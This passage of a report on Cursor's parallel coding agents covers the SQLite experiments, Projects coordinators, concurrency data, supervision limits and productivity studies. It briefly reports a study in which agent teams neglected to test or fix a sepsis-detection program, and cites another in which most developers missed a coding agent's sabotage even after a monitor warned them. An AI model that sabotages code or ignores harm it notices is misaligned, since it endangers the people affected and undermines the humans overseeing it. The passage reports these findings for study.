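One of those changes was to replace Git with a version-control system that Cursor wrote itself. Git uses locks that make one command wait while another finishes. A single developer rarely notices, but hundreds of agents spend a lot of time waiting. The browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, while Lin says the new system has peaked at about 1,000 a second. Every change passes through the new system, so it can also detect collisions early and call in another agent to resolve them.

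More commits do not mean more progress, though. The old system made 68,000 commits with Grok in just under two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, but it also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In January, Lin had told Willison that most commits on the browser project caused no conflicts, but the same approach did not work for the database.

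Lin describes several ways in which the agents got in each other's way, and what Cursor did about them:

| Problem | Cursor's remedy |
|---|---|
| Two planners, unaware of each other, design the same thing differently | Planners make design decisions themselves and never give the same question to two groups |
| Two planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles contradictions |
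| Workers overwrite a conflicting change or give up their own | An uninvolved agent merges the two |
| Everyone adds to the same file until it is huge | Workers report the file, and another agent splits it up while new commits to it wait |
| Agents won't touch central code that needs changing | An agent may break it on purpose and leave a comment explaining why |

The duplicated designs were the old system's biggest problem. With Grok, the old system split the database into 54 packages, three of them for SQL. The new system settled on nine packages early and never added another. In the old system's file with the most conflicts, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 conflicts in the new system's worst file.

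The last remedy in the table relies on the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. After a deliberate change to central code, everything that depends on the old version stops compiling. Each agent that gets an error finds the comment and adapts its own part. This works well in Rust, whose compiler is strict, but it would catch fewer problems in a language with few checks before the program runs.

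Cursor also added review agents. Some reviewed a worker's whole transcript, while others reviewed only the finished code. Lin considers this mix a major reason for the new system's quality, because different reviewers miss different mistakes. Agents also write notes for later agents about unexpected things they encounter, and keep them in a shared folder called the Field Guide.

### What a perfect score leaves open

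Cursor built both systems, chose the task, ran the experiment and reported the results. It had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out because the model kept going into runaway loops and Cursor had no time to adapt the instructions to it. So the system does not work equally well with every strong model.

The code Cursor published is from another run, in which Opus worked without Composer. Cursor graded that run only informally, and Lin writes that the company has only glanced at the code.

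The test suite covers only part of what a database has to do. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains that the suite checks whether answers are correct, but doesn't test speed, memory use, transactions or what happens when several programs use the database at once. A transaction is a group of changes that must all succeed or all fail. For example, when a customer buys a lamp, the database has to both record the order and reduce the stock, or do neither.

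This suite is one of four main sets of tests that SQLite's developers use. Others simulate a power cut during a change, a full disk, a lack of memory, or a damaged or malicious file. A database can answer every query correctly and still lose the lamp order when the power fails. Cursor's versions may handle such cases well, but a perfect score on this suite doesn't show that they do.

SQLite has about 156,000 lines of code, many times more than the new system's versions. The comparison is rough because the languages differ and Lin counts only the engine. Still, the gap is a reason to ask how much of the 835 pages the agents implemented.

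The models had probably also seen SQLite's source code in training, since it is public. They might do worse on a company's private product, even with an equally detailed manual. This exposure does not affect the comparison between the two systems, which used the same models.

### /multitask

Cursor released a much smaller version of this idea to customers on 24 April, in version 3.2. Normally, an agent handles a developer's requests one after another. With `/multitask`, Cursor gives them to subagents that work at the same time. It can also split a single large request into parts. Cursor's */multitask in Agents Window* recommends the command for independent requests and for large tasks that are easy to divide.

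A subagent starts with an empty context and can't see what the developer said earlier, so the main agent has to include everything important in the subagent's instructions. When the subagent finishes, the main agent gets only a final message. This keeps the main conversation short, but the developer may never hear about doubts that came up during the subagent's work.

According to Cursor's *Subagents*, a page of documentation, subagents work in the same folder as the main agent by default and can overwrite each other's changes. The developer has to ask for separate copies:

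```text
/multitask fix these five flaky tests, each in its own environment
```

Each subagent then gets its own worktree or cloud machine, and the main agent merges the branches. Five subagents use roughly five times as many tokens as one agent. A subagent can start its own subagents, but those can't start any more, so there are at most three levels of agents.

Ashley warned when the feature came out that companies would find it harder to oversee subagents spread over many branches and repositories.

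### Projects

On 10 September Cursor released a beta version of Projects, for work that takes more than one conversation. The developer describes the goal to a coordinator, which plans the work and gives tasks to other agents. Lindh explains in *Introducing Projects* that the coordinator, like the planners in the experiments, writes no code. Because it has no tasks of its own, it can answer the developer at any time. Cursor says that when the work is done, the coordinator brings it back for the developer to check.

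A Project runs on a cloud machine. If something needs testing on the developer's own computer, the coordinator starts a local agent there.

Each Project also has files that all its agents share. Suppose an agent discovers that the shop's payment tests work only after someone has started a simulated bank. It records this in the files, so later agents don't have to rediscover it. The files serve much the same purpose as the Field Guide. They can also spread mistakes, because a wrong note reaches every later agent.

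The coordinator can act without a new request. It can run on a schedule, watch the developer's pull requests and fix failed checks, or follow a Slack channel, for example to give each new bug report to an agent. Lindh presents Projects as the practical form of Truell's "third era" and says that developers who use Projects merge more pull requests.

On 10 November Cursor opened Projects to teams. Each member has a separate conversation with their own coordinator, and everyone shares documents and a task board that shows who is doing each task and which pull request belongs to it. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal describes an engineer at Cursor who took over from a colleague as the person on call for urgent problems. The coordinator already had information on which incidents were still open and which channels to watch.

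Coordinators can also communicate with each other. If one person is adding customer reviews to a product page while another redesigns it, their coordinators should detect the overlap and agree to put the reviews into the new design. This is the two-planner problem again, but with each planner working for a different person. Khandelwal doesn't say how often the coordinators miss an overlap, or how the two people find out what their coordinators agreed.

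### A migration, and who reads it

A migration replaces something old throughout a program, such as a library or a way of styling pages. Lindh says Cursor has used Projects for migrations that took hundreds of pull requests. The developer and coordinator agree on an approach, and the developer reads the first pull requests closely. As the changes turn out well, the developer reads less, and the coordinator continues on its own.

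Suppose the online shop wants to replace an old library for dates and times. The coordinator sends agents to find every place that uses it and plans 120 pull requests. The developer reads the first ten line by line. In the third, an agent has put the month before the day, which would confuse British customers. The developer corrects this, the coordinator adds a rule to the shared files, and the next seven pull requests are fine.

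From then on, the developer reads one in ten. The coordinator watches the automated checks, has agents fix any failures, and starts new tasks as colleagues approve the finished ones.

Pull request 84 changes the program that lists each day's orders. The old library used British time, and the new one uses Greenwich time by default. The two times are the same in winter, but in summer an order placed at half past midnight now appears on the previous day's list. The tests pass because they use a date in January.

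If three of the remaining 110 pull requests contain a fault like this, a developer who reads 11 at random has a 73% chance of reading none of the three. Ten good pull requests at the start don't help much, because Lindh describes migrations as "easy to start and difficult to finish", so the awkward cases may well come late, when the developer is reading least. It would be safer to choose what to read by risk, and to read every change to orders or payments however well the earlier pull requests went.

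In January, Cursor's agents migrated part of the company's own code from one web framework to another. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000 over more than three weeks. The result passed the automated checks, but Cursor said it still needed careful review. Splitting such a change into hundreds of pull requests makes it readable, but each one is small enough that skipping its review seems harmless.

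One engineer at Cursor has gone further, with a Project that keeps the design of the company's product consistent. At first the engineer reviewed every fix. Now the coordinator goes through all new pull requests, and Lindh expects it to touch 20 to 100 of them a day. The engineer checks "where attention is needed", but Lindh doesn't explain who decides that. If the coordinator does, the engineer may never look at the mistakes it misses.

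The coordinator also adds an automatic check whenever it detects the same mistake twice. This protects well against known mistakes, but it wouldn't have caught the summer orders.

### Why a team of agents may check less

Other agents could read what the developer no longer reads. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents can be less careful than one agent using the same model. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models with their own software for running agents, not with Cursor.

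One of their tasks was to write a program that reads hospital patients' records and decides who should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating each one cost $4,000. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost $108,000, or $1,080 per test patient, before any other expense. The program could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and staying within the cost limit.

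The study compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the same task among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and about one with Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, the agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at three points, while the other four models dropped by 12 to 17. A stronger model therefore doesn't guarantee a more careful team, and good results from a single agent are weak evidence of how a team will do.

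Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves an issue for someone else to handle. The coders worked only on their own parts. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed sick patients. When an agent did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the program.

They then tried different ways of organising the team. These are the average gains on the sepsis task, across the five models:

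| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 |
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5, possibly chance |
| Written safety document | 15 |
| One coder responsible for safety | 26 |
| Safety document and responsible coder | 32 |

The single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to about four once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The safety document worked differently. It probably made each coder more cautious, but it did not lead to more testing.

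Code reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either. The coder in charge of safety had to make sure that the finished program was safe, and could change any file to do so.

The explanation is less certain for the news task, where testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the drop only with Opus 4.7. A Claude model read the transcripts and judged whether agents had tested or ignored a problem, so those judgements may contain errors. Both programming tasks also had conflicting goals, whereas in most programming work the agents can do what the developer asks.

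Like the eight coders, each of Cursor's workers has one task and knows little about the rest. Lin believes that review agents helped the SQLite runs a lot, which seems to contradict the study. But Lin was looking at whether a database gives correct answers, and did not measure the reviewers' contribution separately.

A developer can try the study's best arrangement in Projects by putting a safety document in the shared files and asking the coordinator to make one agent responsible for the whole result. Cursor's documentation suggests a similar agent, a "verifier" subagent that tests work other agents call finished. But its sample instructions only cover reporting problems, so the developer would have to add permission to fix them in any file. In the date migration, this agent's job would include running the daily order list with a date in July.

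## How many agents developers run, and how they supervise them

Most of Cursor's heaviest users run several agents at once at least occasionally, while most of its other users run one at a time. Developers who run several tend to stop at three or four because they have to answer each agent's questions and read its output.

### Cursor's heaviest users

Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, compares groups of Cursor users over 28 days in 2026. The figures show how many people started a chat with an agent while other agents were still running:

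| Users | At least one other agent running | At least two others running |
|---|---|---|
| Most engaged | 86.6% | 40.4% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 25.2% | 3.1% |

The first row apparently covers the top 1% of users. The second covers people who use Cursor more than the median user but are outside the top 10%. Nearly three-quarters of this second group never started a second agent alongside a first in four weeks.

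These percentages count anyone who has run more than one agent at the same time, even once. A developer who tried a second agent one afternoon counts the same as one who keeps three running all day, so the table doesn't show how much of their time developers spend running more than one agent.

Part of the gap may come from how much each group uses Cursor. Suppose every new chat has a 2% chance of overlapping with another agent. A developer who starts 15 chats in a month has a 26% chance of at least one overlap, and a developer who starts 100 has an 87% chance. These percentages are close to those in the first column, even though the two hypothetical developers have the same habits.

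The second column is harder to explain this way. If 40.4% of the people with 100 chats had run three agents, about 7.5% of those with 15 chats should have done so, but the actual figure is 3.1%. The heaviest users therefore probably do work differently. But Cursor seems to rank users by token use, and three agents use more tokens than one, so running agents in parallel itself helps put people in the top group.

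Among developers in the 90th to 99th percentile, those who wrote Go or TypeScript were also more likely to run several agents at once than those who wrote HTML or CSS. Hollick suggests that running agents in parallel is easiest where an agent can run tests and respond to the results without much help. A test can easily check a calculation, but a person usually has to look at a page to judge its layout.

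Cursor reports an even wider gap for subagents, which 81% of its power users used on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of the middle group. If the chat figures exclude subagents, a developer with one chat and five subagents counts as running one agent.

### Claude Code users

*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, a Jellyfish Research study of 30 days of usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, found that running many agents was rare there too. The study probably dates from the first half of 2026, because it mentions Cursor's browser experiment and uses the term "agentic barrier" for the obstacles to running more agents, as does Jellyfish's half-year report of 23 June, *The State of AI* (Pardinas, 2026).

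Jellyfish counted how many of a user's sessions were active in the same interval and took each user's highest count:

| Most agents active at once | Share of users |
|---|---|
| One or two | 84% |
| Three | 11.4% |
| Four or more | 4.7% |

Unlike Cursor, Jellyfish also measured how much of the time several agents were active. This was only 6.1% of more than seven million active minutes. Even users who had at some point run four or more agents spent over 80% of their active time with just one.

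Jellyfish's main explanation is that developers attend to one agent at a time. They write to one, wait, then write to another, so the agents take turns working. Jellyfish says it can't confirm this from the records.

The 84% also includes many people who hardly used Claude Code. The median user who never ran more than one agent was active for 0.7 hours in the month and committed no code. For users who reached four or more agents, the median was 32.5 hours. The 84% is therefore a poor guide to developers who work with agents every day. The 6.1% is a better one, because occasional users contribute few minutes to it.

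Jellyfish could not detect subagents, so a session that started ten of them still counted as one agent. It had no data from other tools and could not tell whether a user's sessions belonged to one project or several. A session waiting for an answer presumably doesn't count as active, so a developer with five sessions open, four of them waiting, may appear to be running one.

The two companies' figures are consistent. About 16% of the Claude Code users ran three or more agents at least once, which is between the 3.1% and 40.4% for Cursor's two groups.

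In Jellyfish's study, the typical user's peak is above six agents at 2.5% of companies. In an account of Jellyfish's research, the software company Tessl writes that even highly experienced engineers tend to reach their maximum at four, but it goes too far in calling this a hard limit.

### Developers who run many more

Some people run well over four agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the top 1% of its staff who used Codex on a given day regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work that day. Even spread over 24 hours, that averages more than two and a half agents running at once.

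OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that a growing number of the company's researchers ran four or more agents at once, counting subagents. In mid-August, the research staff as a whole used 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own. They build the models and don't pay for the tokens, so they are hardly typical developers. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

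*16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”* (Willison, 2026) collects accounts from individual developers. In October 2025, Peter Steinberger was running three to eight agents in a grid of terminal windows, most of them in the same folder. He had tried worktrees but found the shared folder faster, despite the risk of agents overwriting each other's work. Gergely Orosz thought working with several agents came naturally to senior engineers, who were used to overseeing colleagues' work between interruptions.

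Willison lost a whole feature in February 2026. He knew he'd had it the day before, but couldn't remember which branch, worktree or cloud machine it was in. He had built it in a temporary folder, which a crash had wiped, and Claude Code recovered the code from its session records. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, reports Willison saying that he is worn out by 11 in the morning after starting four agents in parallel.

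There is weak evidence that running several agents is worth the effort. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied seven of its technical staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). Running more agents at once may have been associated with larger estimated time savings, but seven people are too few to separate the effect of extra agents from differences in skill or in the kind of work.

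### How practised users keep track

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) conducted interviews in June with 14 people who regularly ran several coding agents. All of them worked in the same Microsoft research organisation as most of the authors, and half were research interns. They spent 45% of their coding time with several agents, 49% with one and 6% with none. They most commonly ran three agents at once. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, though one person had sent small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions.

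Most participants started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One participant, who ran five or six agents, was nearly always answering their questions or redirecting one of them. Another came back to a window and could not remember or find what they had asked the agent to do.

Eleven of the 14 developers divided their work so that agents would not interfere with each other's output. One had learned that running agents on overlapping work in the same repository could take longer than doing the tasks in sequence, because someone had to reconcile the results. Seven kept notes in text files, which they could read themselves or give to the next agent.

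Ten participants arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance. Five of them split the screen between two to four sessions, which helped them spot status changes but made details easy to miss. The other four participants gave each agent the full screen and switched between agents.

Participants usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, reported an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but participants also missed them most often. An agent might wait several minutes for an answer that takes ten seconds to give.

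### A formula from robot research

People who control several robots have the same problem, and researchers have a formula for how many one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, published it in 2003 and called the result fan-out:

```text
fan-out = 1 + unattended time / attention time
```

Unattended time is how long a robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Attention time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. In *The human is the new bottleneck*, Danjou applies both measures to coding agents.

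Say an agent on the online shop works alone for 20 minutes, and the developer then needs five minutes to read the changes and give new instructions. While that agent works, the developer can attend to four others for five minutes each. The limit is therefore 1 + 20/5 = 5 agents.

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, a developer can supervise at most 1 + 20/10 = 3 agents. Reading the code alone can take that long. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that people who are concentrating read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At 30 lines a minute, a 150-line diff takes five minutes and a 300-line diff takes ten. Developers can therefore supervise fewer agents when each one writes more code in the same 20 minutes, and pull requests in Cursor have grown during 2026.

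Adding agents beyond the limit doesn't get more work done. A developer who spends five minutes on each of ten agents needs 50 minutes to attend to them all. In that time, each agent works for 20 minutes, gets five minutes of attention and waits for the other 25. The developer can shorten the wait only by reading less carefully, and Danjou warns against approving one agent's work just because nine others are waiting.

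Osmani gives similar advice in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, without the formula. He recommends running only as many agents as a developer can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number, even if the program offers 20.

To raise the limit, a developer can lengthen the unattended time or shorten the attention time. Danjou suggests that agents ask one precise question before they start, so they don't stop later with several vague ones. Good tests also help, because they let an agent correct its own mistakes before the developer looks. The developer's knowledge matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, finds that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the subject well.

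Attention time also falls when one instruction goes to several agents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) makes this point about groups of robots that receive a single command. In November 2025, Willison gave six agents the same instructions for updating six different repositories. A coordinator writes the instructions itself, but the developer still has to decide how much of the result to check.

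### What the formula leaves out

Attention time grows with the number of agents, although the simple calculation treats it as fixed. Before giving an instruction, the developer has to choose which agent to look at and remember what it was doing. If this takes three minutes each time, attention time in the first example rises from five minutes to eight, and the limit falls from five agents to three and a half. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining this context was the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

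Three agents may also stop in the same minute, leaving two waiting for the developer. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added such delays to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. The number of drones the person was predicted to be able to control fell by up to 67%.

Most of that waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even for a highly automated system, in which the operator dealt only with exceptions, accounting for waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by 36%. If the same reductions applied to coding agents, the limit of five would fall to between one and three. The comparison is rough, because waiting can cause a drone to crash but usually just wastes time with a coding agent.

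Some work can't occupy many agents. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of robots sent to reach two targets, where a third robot has nothing useful to do. In the shop, five agents are little help if four of their tasks depend on database changes made in the first task.

Long unattended times are not always good, either. A slow model may work for an hour on something a faster one finishes in 20 minutes. The formula then gives a higher limit, even though each agent does less per hour. Robots can appear to make good progress towards a target while heading into a dead end, and a coding agent can likewise spend an hour building on a misunderstanding while its tests keep passing.

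Tests with robots have found higher limits than most developers report for coding agents. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which the benefit of adding simulated robots began to level off at about eight. That number probably depended heavily on the task, and sending a robot to a new place on a map presumably takes less thought than reading a diff.

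### Longer conversations with cloud agents

The amount of attention an agent needs also depends on how often the developer has to reply to it. Cursor has published figures from June 2026 for conversations that people, rather than automated triggers, had with cloud agents. A turn is normally one message from the developer and the agent's response:

| Length of conversation | Conversations that opened a PR | PRs that merged |
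|---|---|---|
| One turn | About a third | 67% |
| 12 turns or more | More than four in five | 59% |

About 22% of one-turn conversations led to a merged pull request, compared with at least 47% of long ones. Cursor presents this under the heading "A few more turns go a long way".

But the figures don't show that sending another message makes success more likely. Some people ask a cloud agent a single question and never want a pull request. Others give up when the first attempt is hopeless, so conversations that reach 12 turns are mostly ones the developer thought worth continuing. Long conversations probably also include harder tasks, which may be why fewer of their pull requests merged.

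Longer conversations also take far more supervision. At these rates, 100 messages produce about 22 merged pull requests in one-turn conversations but at most five in 12-turn conversations. Those five may be much larger or more valuable, but a developer who wants to run many agents at once has good reason to give them tasks that a single clear request can cover.

### A control panel for parallel agents

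After their interviews, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a web application that runs beside a developer's usual coding tools. It has a planner, a recorder and a dashboard.

The planner reads the task list and the code, then suggests which tasks can run together. For the shop's delivery charge and discount tasks, it should detect that both change the same file and recommend doing one after the other. It also marks tasks that depend on another task's result. The developer can change the plan before starting the agents. In Cursor's Agents Window, developers have to work out the order themselves.

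The recorder saves each conversation and writes a short and a longer summary, so the developer can catch up without reading everything. The dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need help. If the shop's backend agent stops to ask about refunds, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. The developer answers in the agent's terminal.

In August 2026 the researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at the company, 15 of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on a small app with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes to complete six tasks on a different app with only GitHub Copilot. The researchers varied which app and which set-up came first. Each set of tasks included two that changed the same file, two that had to be done in order, and one that needed a product decision.

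| Result, average per person | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of seven | 3.63 | 6.19 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 finished all six tasks, compared with eight without it. They also found keeping track of the agents less tiring. The speed advantage might have been larger if the fastest developers had not run out of tasks.

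The test doesn't show which part of ParallelPilot helped. Participants watched a five-minute video about supervising agents before using ParallelPilot, and six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowing to ask which tasks conflict. The test compared ParallelPilot with Copilot, and the gain over Cursor's Agents Window could well be smaller because that window already lists every agent in one place.

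The test also left out reviewing code, merging branches and managing pull requests, so in ordinary work the 16 developers would still have had most of the reading left to do. The researchers checked that the reported changes existed, but did not measure how well participants verified or understood them.

### Knowing an agent has finished, and knowing it is right

ParallelPilot made agents easier to monitor but did not make their work noticeably easier to check. Of the 16 participants, nine saw no difference in how easy the output was to check, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without. Participants' sense of control rose from 3.94 to 4.31 out of seven, and their success in redirecting agents rose from 3.94 to 4.13. Neither change was statistically significant, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a small improvement.

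A dashboard can show that the refund task has finished, but the developer has to read the code or try some orders to find out whether the agent refunds the right amount.

Some participants felt they knew the code less well with ParallelPilot. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which was tedious but refreshed their memory. With the summaries, one said they ended up "not thinking as hard", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Relying on the summaries saves time on keeping track of agents, but it can make it harder to step in later, when an agent has a problem that the summary doesn't explain.

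Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their code. 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitoring program explicitly warned them. Most agents don't sabotage code, but an ordinary mistake can be just as hard to see in a long diff.

Long and colleagues recommend letting developers go quickly from each summary to the code and evidence behind it, with more detail for riskier tasks. In the shop, a short status message may be enough for a corrected label. For a change to refunds, the program could open the diff and test results before letting the developer mark the task as done.

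## What is known about output and code quality

The most careful studies of Cursor's effects cover 2024 and 2025, when developers mostly worked with one agent in the editor. Their results on speed conflict, and one found that code became more complicated in projects using Cursor. Most figures for 2026 come from Cursor itself and measure activity, such as edits and merged pull requests.

### METR's randomised trial

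In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do some of their tasks with AI and some without (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in a project they already worked on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

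When developers could use AI, most worked in the Cursor editor of the time with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Its agent could already edit files and run commands. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so it's unlikely that the AI tasks were simply harder. But the setting was difficult for an agent. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI, though a single participant is weak evidence.

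Developers using AI spent less time writing code, researching and testing, but they spent the time they saved on writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. Someone running several agents can use the waiting time for another task, but still has to write prompts and review the output.

METR (2025) reported in August that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of tasks. The model ran in a harness called Inspect ReAct rather than in Cursor. METR reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

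METR began a second trial the same month, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

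Some participants also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer starts an agent on the shop's refunds at 10:00, works on the delivery charge in the meantime, and finishes both at 11:00. Each task took an hour by the clock, but the developer worked only one hour in total. A trial that times single tasks can therefore miss the time that parallel agents are supposed to save.

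In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI tools made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey.

### More merged code at companies

In November 2025 Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago published a study of Cursor's agent. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the study drew on 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers. Its main result is based on only 24 organisations that had Cursor and eight that did not have it at the time.

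Cursor released the agent in November 2024 and later made it the standard way to generate code. After that, weekly merges at the 24 organisations rose by 39% relative to the other eight. For example, if weekly merges went from 100 to 150 at organisations with Cursor and from 100 to 108 at those without it, the relative rise would be about 39% (150/108 ≈ 1.39), because merges at the organisations with Cursor would presumably have grown by 8% anyway.

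Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, did not rise significantly in the following six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, says the average number of lines and files in a merged pull request stayed about the same, so the companies don't seem to have reached 39% by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

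The comparison group has only eight organisations, so one unusual company could noticeably shift the result. Companies that bought Cursor early may also have been hiring faster or trying other AI tools. The study covers the agent in Cursor's editor before version 2.0 and doesn't show what happens when a developer runs four agents at once.

### Two fast months in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study released the same month, reported less favorable results. The researchers searched GitHub for projects that contained Cursor's configuration files and found 806 with at least ten stars, which work like bookmarks or likes. These projects had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers followed them until August 2025.

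For each project that had adopted Cursor, the researchers looked for three that had not but seemed about equally likely to do so. They estimated this likelihood from each project's age and its activity over time, including monthly activity for the previous six months, so a fast-growing project was likely to be matched with other fast-growing ones. Matched projects also had to share the same main programming language. This gave 1,380 comparison projects, some of which were matched more than once.

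| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6%, possibly chance |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, possibly chance |
| Warnings | +30.3% |
| Complexity | +41.6% |

Projects gained speed only in the first two months, which the average for lines added doesn't show. They had 55% more commits in the first month and 14.5% more in the second. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

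The warnings come from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs, security problems and parts that will be hard to maintain. Some are false alarms. Larger programs get more warnings, and Cursor projects had more code. In a separate analysis, He and colleagues found that Cursor projects had no more warnings than other projects that grew in the same way. Their code was still about 9% more complex, which made it somewhat harder to follow.

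More complicated code slows down later work, which may explain part of the lost speed. But the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise several times more than it did to cancel the whole gain. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor, which can't be detected from a configuration file because the file shows only that somebody tried it.

In months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, the projects kept some extra speed. That fits the researchers' explanation, but people are also more likely to edit these files when they are busy with the project anyway.

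### Why both studies can be right

A revert and a complexity score measure different kinds of trouble. Here are two ways to calculate the shop's delivery charge:

```js
// Complexity 3
function deliveryCharge(order) {
  if (order.subtotal < 50) {
    if (order.country === "UK") {
      return 5;
    }
    return 12;
  }
  return 0;
}

// Complexity 2
function deliveryCharge(order) {
  if (order.subtotal >= 50) return 0;
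  if (order.country === "UK") return 5;
  return 12;
}
```

Both give every customer the same price. SonarQube adds a point for each condition, and more points when one condition is nested inside another. The difference is small here, but five conditions in a row score 5, while five nested inside each other score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15.

If an agent writes the nested version, the tests pass and nobody has a reason to revert it. The next developer who has to add a charge for Northern Ireland takes a little longer to see where it belongs. A company can therefore merge more code and revert no more of it than before, yet still make its program harder to change, which the Chicago study's measures would not show.

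The two studies also looked at different groups of developers. Half of the open-source projects had three contributors or fewer, and volunteers can stop using Cursor whenever it annoys them. Companies have paid for it, and many require a review before merging. The 24 organisations were existing customers who got a better agent, while the 806 projects had just adopted Cursor, so the projects' first two months probably include a lot of enthusiastic experimentation.

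It is still unclear whether companies keep their speed because they review more carefully, because their staff keep using the tool, or because complexity takes longer to slow them down.

### Adding agents to a project that already uses AI

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to agents that open their own pull requests, including Cursor's agent, Codex and Claude Code. It gives no separate result for Cursor. Most of the projects began using such agents between April and June 2025.

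In projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In projects that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor, commits rose by 4% and lines added by 1%, and either increase could be due to chance. Complexity rose by about 35% in both groups.

This result is discouraging for a team that already uses Cursor's editor and is considering cloud agents. However, in the projects with an AI editor, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent's pull request. The agents can't have caused that earlier complexity, but the editor may have. The comparison is also limited, because these 167 projects were compared with only 92 others.

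### What happens to Cursor's pull requests

A few studies from 2026 report results for Cursor separately. All of them use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub in 2025, so their data overlaps heavily and they don't independently confirm each other.

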